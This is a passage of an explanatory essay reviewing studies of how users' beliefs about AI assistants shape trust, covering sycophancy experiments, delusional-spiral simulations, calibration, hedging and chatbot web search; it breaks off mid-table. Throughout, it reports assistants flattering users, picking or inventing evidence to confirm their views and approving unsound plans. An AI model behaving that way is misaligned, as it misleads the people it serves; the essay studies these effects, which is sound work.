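An assistant could plausibly approve unsound plans at a rate well above the calculator reader's 5%, though the two studies described here did not measure that rate and so cannot confirm a figure of 80%. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, on three sets of questions in which the user states a view. The model agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user's view would agree about half the time. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,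 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 accounts of personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

### Evidence chosen to agree with the user

A bare yes carries little information, but assistants usually add reasons and examples. A user may feel safer with those because she can judge them for herself. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show how true examples can still mislead someone who is wrong about how the chatbot picks them.

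In this model, a user is trying to work out a pattern. She has seen some data, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She picks a guess *g* according to those probabilities, tells it to the chatbot and gets another piece of data, *d*₁. If the chatbot ignores her guess and draws its data from the world, each reply tends to favour the hypotheses that predict the world well. Given enough replies, her belief settles on the truth, or on the closest hypothesis she has considered.

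A sycophantic chatbot instead draws *d*₁ from *p*(*d* | *g*), the data she would expect to see if her guess were right. She doesn't know this and updates as if the data came from the world:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*′) *p*(*h*′ | *d*₀)

The sum runs over every hypothesis *h*′. To find the average belief such users end up with, Batista and Griffiths weight each outcome by its probability. The chance that a user sees *d*₁ is Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *g*) *p*(*g* | *d*₀), summed over every guess *g* the user might have made. This equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel. Summing the remaining terms over every possible *d*₁ gives *p*(*h* | *d*₀), the belief the users started with.

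On average, then, users learn nothing from the chatbot's reply. But a user who sticks to her guess keeps seeing data that fit it, so she becomes more and more certain of it. Suppose 100 users all give the truth a 30% chance, and 30 of them type it in as their guess. After a long conversation, those 30 are nearly sure of the truth and the other 70 are nearly sure of something false, so the average belief in the truth is still about 30%.

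These users' only mistake is to assume that the chatbot shows them a fair sample, which someone who thinks of an assistant as a search engine could easily do. None of them reasons badly or wants the chatbot to agree with her.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed each player the numbers 2-4-6 and asked for the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, players saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose the second and third sequences.

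| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players with the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and both groups became more confident. The random sequences helped because most of them broke whatever narrow rule the player had in mind. Players who saw random sequences found the correct rule most often and also lost the most confidence, which was appropriate, since about 70% of them still had the rule wrong.

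The contrast between random sequences and the default chatbot is large, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The difference in discovery between chatbots that confirmed the player's rule and those that contradicted it could be due to chance. In the random group, 16% of players gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the −56.8 leaves out some people who may have given up. The puzzle was abstract, and players had nothing at stake. The report of the experiment doesn't include a measure of how players thought the chatbot chose its sequences, so the results are consistent with the explanation but don't test its central assumption.

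### Users who know that the assistant may flatter them

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, found that understanding how the assistant picks its replies only partly protects a user from delusional spiralling. This is their term for growing dangerously confident of an outlandish belief over long conversations with a chatbot. A group called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases.

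Slightly simplified, their user updates like this after each reply, where *H* is a claim about the world and ∝ means "is proportional to":

new belief in *H* ∝ *p*′(reply | *H*) × old belief in *H*

The term *p*′ contains what the paper calls "the user's mental model of the bot", which it keeps separate from how the bot actually behaves. This term plays the same role as *a* and *b* in the worked example.

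They then simulated 100-round conversations. The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round she states the view she leans towards. The bot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. With probability π, it reports whatever will most strengthen the view she just stated, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly. A conversation counts as a catastrophic spiral if she ever becomes 99% sure of the false claim.

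When the user assumed that the bot was impartial, spirals were very rare if it never flattered her. They became more common the more often it flattered her, and the increase was already detectable at a rate of 10%. At 100%, half of all conversations ended in a spiral. Restricting the bot to true evidence made spirals less common but did not eliminate them, because the bot could still choose which truths to mention.

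The informed user knows that the bot may flatter her but not how often. She starts by treating every rate of flattery as equally likely, then uses the replies to infer both the real rate and whether the claim is true. She spiralled far less often than the uninformed user, but at rates between 10% and 50% she still spiralled more often than with a bot that never flattered. From 60% upwards her risk fell, because the flattery became obvious.

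A user who knows the bot may flatter her has to judge from the same replies both whether it is flattering her and whether she is right. She would expect agreement in either case. When the bot is mostly honest, she is correct to give its replies some weight, but an unlucky run of agreement can then move her far toward a false belief. True but selected evidence was even harder for her to see through, and a bot limited to it misled informed users more often than one that could invent things.

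This proves that even a perfect reasoner who knows about sycophancy can still spiral, but it doesn't estimate how many real people do. The simulated user's only source of information is the bot, so she never looks anything up or talks to a friend. Some well-known real cases resemble hers, though. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

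Users who notice sycophancy disagree about its cause. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some see it as a by-product of training, some as a business decision to keep people engaged, and some as the fault of users who write contradictory prompts. Someone who blames the prompts may conclude that a carefully worded question will get an unbiased answer, and trust that answer more than she should.

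The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much of it to share with a stranger. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, while the rest decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet the gap between the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who had used it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the gap to grow.

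Their explanation fits the worked example well. If people expect an assistant to agree with them, they can discount the agreement and still use the information. Flattery then harms them only when it exceeds what they are used to. When the researchers made the chatbot much more sycophantic, it narrowed the gap less, but still did not widen the gap compared with no chatbot. The gap also narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less, as expected if experience teaches people how much to discount. An update that makes an assistant more flattering could therefore be most dangerous to users who had judged the old version correctly.

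These results are consistent with the number puzzle. Batista and Griffiths compared a sycophantic chatbot with a fair sample of evidence, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. A biased adviser can be worse than an unbiased one and still better than none, particularly if it mentions some of the arguments against the user's view. In the puzzle, a chatbot that only confirmed the player's guess gave her no evidence against it.

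What users check may also shape how companies design assistants. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) analyse a company that wants its model to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the advertised ones. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best with a model that exaggerates, giving answers further from what the user expected than its evidence supports, because a precise source would give bold answers. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best with a model that is sycophantic in at least some answers, because agreeing with the user avoids scrutiny. This result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that companies reason this way. But it suggests that checking only what sounds wrong, which seems sensible for one user, could make replies worse for everyone.

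### From tasks seen to tasks unseen

People also make mistakes when they see an assistant succeed at one task and then trust it with another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for a person's belief that a model will answer question *x* correctly, once she has seen its answer to question *x*′.

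A better model can give a user more wrong answers if she overestimates what it can do. In one example, the first model can do only arithmetic, while the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is right whenever the first is, and also on multivariable calculus. But a user who sees it do advanced calculus may reasonably use it for all her mathematics. If she asks equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong, while a user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers.

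Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in which people predicted how a model would do on one question, saw its answer to another and could then revise their prediction. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the revisions, and used it to score how well eight models' performance matched what people would expect of them. When relying on a wrong answer was treated as no worse than passing up a right one, GPT-4 scored highest. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, it scored lowest, because its successes led people to expect too much. The difference was small, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the best-scoring model. All eight models are now obsolete, but people probably still generalise in the same way.

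How people think of an assistant affects what they infer from its performance. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. In their experiment, 117 people delegated an easy and a hard set of maths problems to either a human or ChatGPT over 60 rounds. ChatGPT solved 66% of both sets, while humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard one, so it was best to use ChatGPT only for the hard problems. When ChatGPT had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both sets, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Participants who saw it as humanlike seem to have reasoned that anyone who could solve the hard problems could also solve the easy ones.

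The same assumption can also discourage people from using a good system. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a mostly accurate parenting chatbot. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to fit one, or recommend baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw mistakes like the baby food answer, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable mistakes.

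A later experiment did not find this pattern. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and then let them bid to use it. People bid less after seeing more errors, from 27 cents after one error in ten diagrams to 21 cents after five. But errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. The researchers suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of mistakes if they can see it clearly, as they do with pocket calculators, which are very good at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The errors in this study fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, a clearer pattern than an assistant's users usually see.

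Users' beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over between tasks that have little in common. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to correct grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. It was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. When people rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. In the worked example, a user's 5% estimate for unsound plans might come only from a month of well-corrected emails, which have little to do with plans.

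### Where readers depart from the formula

Biswas and colleagues found that, within a task, people revised their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. If the calculator reader were equally cautious about her plan, a yes from the assistant would raise her confidence in it from 50% to about 73% instead of 95%. She would still act, but a slightly larger possible loss would stop her. Slow updating protects her from a single misleading reply, but it also makes her slow to revise her idea of the assistant when her plans go badly.

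The formula also leaves out how a reply makes someone feel, which was a poor guide to whether it changed their mind in a study by Naveed and Fain. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. Participants found the version that put accuracy first less satisfying than the most sycophantic one, and rated it as less respectful (3.7 against 4.5 out of 5). But they changed their opinions in 36% of discussions with the accurate version and 39% with the sycophantic one, which was not a significant difference.

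Some effects may not depend on changing what users believe about the facts. In experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic replies about a personal conflict made participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The researchers point out that validation is rewarding in itself because people like to think of themselves as good. A user could therefore know that the assistant sides with everyone and still enjoy its validation enough to put off apologising. The effects held whether the replies read as humanlike or machine-like, and whatever the participants' attitudes to AI, which would be surprising if the effects depended entirely on what participants took the assistant to be. However, the sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less often, so part of the effect may come from what they left out.

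Chandra and colleagues say that their simulation covers only beliefs and leaves out other problems seen in real cases, such as spending too much time with the chatbot and withdrawing from friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect in its title develops over time. The confidant reader in the worked example gives the assistant's yes almost no weight and doesn't act on it, so the calculation counts her as safe, but she may still come to find talking to her sister hard work.

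## When users treat the assistant as a calculator

Someone who treats an assistant as a calculator expects it to compute its answer from what she typed, and expects that answer to be correct and the same every time, whoever asks. Few people question a calculator's answer to 17 × 24. If they check anything, they check that they pressed the right keys, much as Norman's participants kept pressing CLEAR. A user who treats an assistant this way may reread her question carefully and never check the reply.

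### The machine heuristic

Part of this belief is older than AI assistants. In *The MAIN Model* (2008), the communications researcher Shyam Sundar described a "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that people apply when they think a machine produced something. In one of his examples, people reason that if a machine chose a news story, then "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias" (quoted in Waddell, 2025). A reader who follows this rule trusts the selection without looking at which stories the machine chose.

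The heuristic also affects what people disclose. In a later experiment by Sundar, 160 people made airline reservations and were more likely to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. People who already believed strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy disclosed more to the machine than other participants did, but no more to the human. That confidence is justified for a pocket calculator, which doesn't send data anywhere. An assistant usually sends what the user types to the company that runs it, a step that none of the people who drew diagrams of ChatGPT included.

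*Machine heuristic* (2024) turned the idea into a seven-item questionnaire, using three surveys of 1,129 people in total. The descriptions of machines associated with the heuristic fell into six groups: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Seeing a machine as rigid may help explain why people trust it, even though the word sounds like a complaint. Someone who thinks a machine is rigid won't expect it to change its answer to suit her opinion.

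Presenting language models as machines doesn't always create this belief, since the video that did so made viewers less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

### Where the belief is true

Many current assistants can write and run a short program. If a user asks for the total of 40 expenses, the program adds them up as exactly and repeatably as a calculator would. The assistant can still set up the wrong sum, for example by treating an annual bill as a monthly one. A person using a calculator can make the same mistake, but she may notice it because she enters the numbers herself. With an assistant, she sees only the total unless the reply includes the working.

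The belief fails when the assistant composes an answer instead of calculating it, because the answer then depends on how the user words the question. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that language models tend to go along with whatever a prompt assumes. They give the example of a user who types "Explain why lockdowns were useless during the COVID-19 pandemic" and gets a fluent case for that conclusion. If she thinks the assistant worked it out, she will mistake her own assumption for its finding. Asking the opposite question would show her the problem, but people don't check a calculator's answers that way. Germani and Spitale present no measurements to support their argument, but they propose rewording prompts slightly and measuring how much the answers change.

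Agreement is a related failure. A calculator has no equivalent of the tendency to side with the user that Naveed and Fain measured.

Estimates are harder to spot. The figure in "A job search takes about 4.2 months" might come from a published average, or the model might have produced it because a number of roughly that size usually follows such words. In either case, the decimal point makes it look calculated.

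### People with AI stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether people who doubt their own knowledge still decline to answer when an AI is available. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

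In the first experiment, some participants could ask the live model each question. From the second experiment onwards, the researchers showed wrong answers they had recorded from it earlier. In the last three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions participants declined to answer.

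| Experiment | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no money at stake | 812 in both rows | 17% | 1% |
| 2: on request, money at stake | | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, no money at stake | 843 in both rows | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, reminder of the money at each question | | 41% | 8% |
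| 4: advice appears automatically, no money at stake | 853 in both rows | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice appears automatically, money at stake | | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been right. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, people with no money at stake had an average confidence of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

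Having money at stake made people more careful. They asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3), and those with AI got more answers right. But people with AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. Based on the averages from experiment 3, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it would lose about 3 cents.

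Someone who believes that the AI is nearly always right is being reasonable when she answers instead of declining, but her belief about the AI is wrong. That fits the calculator model, but the experiments didn't measure what participants took the AI to be. People who thought of the AI as a search engine might have behaved the same way, since the colour of a football shirt is more something to look up than to work out. Marcoccia and colleagues list other explanations, including that having any answer to hand makes committing to one feel less risky.

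The bigger limit is that the study was designed so that the AI was almost always wrong. Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually right. When the researchers tried the questions on three stronger models, all of them failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. With those models, many of the people who took the advice would have been right to take it.

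### The confidence that readers infer

A calculator displays every answer in the same way because all its answers are equally reliable. An assistant's answers vary in reliability, and the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words can serve as a measure of its confidence, which often helps identify the doubtful ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of that information reaches the reader.

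The researchers showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation. Each person read answers to 40 questions, which were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities in two ways.

The first is calibration error. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence and, for each group *m*, compared the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

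calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × | confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ |

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in the group and *N* is the total. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of them are right. She gives another 40 answers a 60% chance, and half of them are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. For all three models, readers' calibration error was much larger than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because readers were too confident.

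The second measure is AUC, used earlier for detectors. Here it is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The models scored 0.75 to 0.78, while readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the text conveyed almost none of this difference to readers.

The overconfidence is probably smaller with today's assistants. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who assumes an assistant is 90% reliable would be much closer to the truth with a current model on ordinary questions. The AUC result is more worrying, because a reader who can't tell which answers are doubtful will accept the few wrong ones along with the rest.

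In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the wording followed the model's probability *p*, with two cut-off points θ₁ and θ₂:

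- "not sure" if *p* is at most θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if *p* is between θ₁ and θ₂
- "sure" if *p* is above θ₂.

Readers' calibration and AUC both improved when the analysis kept only the estimates from cases where the wording happened to match. So a plain phrase can give readers much of the missing information, as long as the assistant uses it only when it is true.

### Approval that looks objective

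Cheng and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that sycophantic replies about a conflict made people less willing to apologise. They added another experiment to the version of their paper that *Science* published in March 2026. They asked 801 people to imagine themselves in a dispute, without telling them that an online community had judged their side to be in the wrong. Each person read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The researchers told some people that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, though an AI had written all of the replies.

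People trusted the approving reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their views about as much. Based on the machine heuristic, one might have expected approval from an AI to have more effect.

The more objective participants thought the adviser was, the more an approving reply convinced them that they were in the right and the less willing it made them to repair the relationship. The Bayesian account of sycophancy predicts this, because approval is stronger evidence when it comes from someone impartial. However, the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so some participants may have rated the adviser as objective because its reply had already persuaded them.

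People are also poor judges of objectivity. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants used descriptions such as "fair" and "objective" about as often for the sycophantic AI as for the other version. An assistant therefore protects a user who sees it as a calculator by approving of fewer bad plans, not by adopting a neutral, businesslike tone.

### From sums to personal questions

People ask assistants questions that a calculator can't answer, such as "Should I leave my job?" *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studies "oracle use", in which people seek judgements and decisions from AI on subjective personal questions. It distinguishes four tasks. In each, a user can ask the assistant to settle the matter or to help her settle it herself.

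| Task | Oracle request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
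| Expressing oneself | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

A language model sorted messages into these eight types, or into a ninth for everything else. It agreed with two human experts 72% and 74% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. The researchers applied it to about 68,000 public messages. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and the rest from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. They also built a tool that let 52 people donate the labels for 140,834 of their own messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026, without sharing the text.

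In both public collections, over 90% of the requests about understanding people or judging right and wrong were oracle requests, compared with about 45% of the requests about choosing what to do.

The trend depends on what one counts. Among the donors' personal questions, the odds that a question was an oracle request rose by 40% a year, even when the researchers compared each person only with themselves. At that rate, a share of 50% one year would become 58% the next. As a share of everything the donors typed, oracle requests didn't rise significantly, partly because people asked the assistant to write personal messages for them less often. In WildChat, the overall share was flat from 2023 to 2024, although requests to interpret people and situations became more common. The researchers recruited donors who already used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, so the increase is good evidence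 only about people like them.

Before seeing their results, the donors each ranked the roles in which they had used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" A developer who asks users whether they let the assistant decide things for them will therefore underestimate how often this happens.

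An oracle request doesn't prove that the user sees the assistant as an oracle. People also ask their friends "Was my manager unfair?", and a friend would find it odd to be asked instead for the factors that might shape the answer. To test how much it matters that people think they're talking to an AI, the researchers had 520 people discuss a real decision with a chat partner introduced as either an AI or another participant. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to the "AI" and 11% of messages to the "human". An AI played both parts but was told to act human in one, so some of the difference may come from how it behaved.

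People who used warmer metaphors for AI were more likely to make oracle requests, which doesn't fit a pure calculator model. Many of these users probably believe both that the assistant is accurate and that it is on their side. A user who believes both has two reasons to accept its verdict on her job.

An assistant may gain more of this authority because nobody can fully explain its answers. In Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari point out that many traditional oracles relied on chance, such as opening the Bible at random. Nobody could explain how the answer arose, and it seemed disinterested because no person had chosen it. But a page opened at random really is indifferent to what the reader hopes to find, while the answers of an assistant that tends to agree with its users depend partly on what they hope to hear.

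### One reply, rewritten

Suppose a user writes that she has $18,000 in savings, spends $2,600 a month and plans to leave her job at the end of March, and adds, "That's the right decision, isn't it?" The assistant replies:

> Yes. You have 6.9 months of savings and a job search takes about 4.2 months, so leaving in March is the right decision.

Only the 6.9 is a calculation. The 4.2 is an estimate, and its decimal place implies more precision than is justified. The assistant assumes, without saying so, that her spending will stay the same after she leaves. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that this is common, because models tend to fill in missing details and commit to an answer where a person would ask a question. The assistant also mentions nothing that counts against the plan. Calling it "the right decision" is a judgement about how much risk she should accept, which arithmetic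 can't settle. To a user who thinks the assistant computes its answers, all of this looks as reliable as the division.

A safer reply keeps the sum and separates it from the rest:

> $18,000 divided by $2,600 a month is 6.9 months, so your savings would last until late October if your spending doesn't change. If you also had to pay $500 a month for health insurance, they would run out in late September. I can't calculate how long it will take you to find a job. If it took ten months, you would be about $8,000 short, even without the insurance. Whether that risk is worth taking is up to you. What would you do if you had no offer by August?

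The division has no hedge because it doesn't need one. If she had asked only for 18,000 divided by 2,600, "6.9" would be a complete and safe reply, as long as the assistant had run the calculation or checked it. A warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help her judge this answer, and she would learn to skip such warnings.

A weakness of the new reply is its length. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident, so she might be surer of the whole reply and not just of the division.

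Developers can make an assistant more likely to give replies like the second one. In *LLMs as Oracles*, models were less likely to give a verdict when told that the user wanted to work the matter out for herself. When the models had to decide for themselves what the user's goal was, three commercial models assumed that she wanted a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time. On four smaller models, further training on pairs of replies, with the one that avoided a verdict marked as better, worked about as well as stating the user's goal.

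Given one reply of each kind, 198 people preferred the retrained model's 46% of the time. Asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained model's 53% of the time, which could be chance. The researchers haven't tested whether such replies change what people go on to ask or do.

### The cost of hedging

An assistant that hedged everything would cause a different harm, because models now often know more than their users, and a user who overrules a better-informed assistant will usually make things worse. Even with the old models in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rejected the model's multiple-choice answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. In the film experiments, money made people warier, which helped them because the advice was bad but would have hurt them if it had been good.

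Hedging can help or hurt a user, depending on which answers are hedged. In an invented example, an assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and a user would get 70% right on her own, whichever questions she tried. If a warning on every answer leads her to replace 20 of them at random with her own, she ends up with 90 right. If the assistant instead hedges only 10 answers, including four of its five mistakes, and she replaces those 10 with her own guesses, she gets 96 right, only one more than if she had accepted every answer. If she looks those 10 up in a reliable source, she gets 99.

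Most of the benefit of a hedge comes from the user looking up the answer. This may be why Steyvers and colleagues found that matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people see which answers were doubtful but didn't make their own answers more accurate. They knew when to distrust the model but had no better answer to use instead. A useful hedge therefore includes what to check and where, such as "ask your employer when your health cover ends".

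Personal questions need more care, because only parts of them have a right answer. How long a job search will take is a factual question, and an assistant may well estimate it better than the user can. Refusing to give a figure would leave her with her own guess, so the assistant should give a range and explain what it is based on. But how much risk she should accept depends on her values, and greater accuracy doesn't make the assistant's answer to that question more authoritative.

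Some people will still want a verdict. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 6 of the 52 donors leaned towards being told what to do, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance. A verdict is often harmless. The researchers class "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" as an oracle request, but answering it with a list of considerations would waste the user's time without making her any safer.

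## When users treat the assistant as a search engine

Someone who treats an assistant as a search engine believes that the answer already exists somewhere and that the assistant has fetched it. Nearly half of the people in the Searchlight survey thought that a chatbot looks up answers in a database, which is close to this belief. It leads people to assume four things:

- a source stands behind each sentence
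- the text is up to date
- anyone else who asked would see the same answer
- the assistant answered the question without taking sides.

A real search engine doesn't fully meet these expectations either, since it may tailor its results to the user or rank an old page first. But it shows where each result comes from and lets the user compare several, while an assistant usually merges its sources into one text.

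### How an assistant gets its answer

An assistant without web access writes its reply from patterns it learned in training. Its sentences don't come from specific web pages, and it has no information about events after its training data ends.

An assistant with web access first decides whether to search. If it does, it turns the user's message into one or more short queries, reads the results, and writes a reply that combines them with what it learned in training. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines these steps in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Only about 6% of the replies involved a web search, although the share rose over time. Many of the others probably didn't need one, because people also ask assistants for help with tasks like rewriting an email.

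How often an assistant searches the web depends heavily on the product. When the researchers sent the same 1,000 messages to one model from each company, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Messages about travel led to a search more often than messages about health, so an answer about hotels is more likely to draw on a current web page than an answer about a drug.

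Searching doesn't always improve the answer. When a model had chosen to search for a message, the researchers had it answer again with search turned off. A language model then scored both sets of answers out of 5 for factual accuracy. GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. All four models scored highest on the messages they had chosen to answer without searching, probably because those were easier. An answer given without searching can therefore be good, but the user can't trace it to a source.

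Even when the assistant searches, two people who ask the same question may get answers from different pages. Amani and colleagues found that the models drew on earlier messages in the conversation when writing search queries, and that each platform's search engine favoured particular websites. Some claims in the replies also came from pages the models had read but not cited.

### What users make of the links

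Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues tested whether people understand a chatbot's searches better when they can see more of the process (*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, 2025). They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and watched them think aloud while doing four search tasks, such as identifying a mushroom. Each person used four versions of a GPT-4 chatbot, which all searched the web but displayed different things below the answer.

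| Version | Shown below the answer | Average satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 5.00 |
| 2 | Links to sources | 4.60 |
| 3 | Links and the search query | 3.38 |
| 4 | Links, the query, and a yes or no to "Is the response in source documents?" | 4.33 |

Most participants could say in general terms that a chatbot is a model trained on a large amount of text, but few could use this to explain a particular answer. One person first said that the chatbot calculates the next word, then said that it finds resources in a database and assembles a response from them. Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot was like a search engine.

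Participants noticed the links more than any other addition, liked them and often opened them. But most didn't realise from the links that the chatbot had searched the web. The three who did already knew more than most about what chatbots can do. Some participants had seen other chatbots invent links or add them after writing an answer, so they weren't sure what these links were for. The researchers had included the search query to show that the chatbot used earlier messages. No participant interpreted it that way, but some found it useful for continuing the search in an ordinary search engine.

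The extra information therefore helped people check answers more than it helped them understand the chatbot. Satisfaction may have fallen because people could see more of the chatbot's faults. But everyone used the four versions in the same order, so they may also have become tired or more critical as they went on. The participants were mostly young designers and computer scientists from the researchers' network, and the general public may find the links even harder to interpret.

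### Whether links help people reject wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how links affect people's reliance on AI answers. They asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented AI system that was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

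| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
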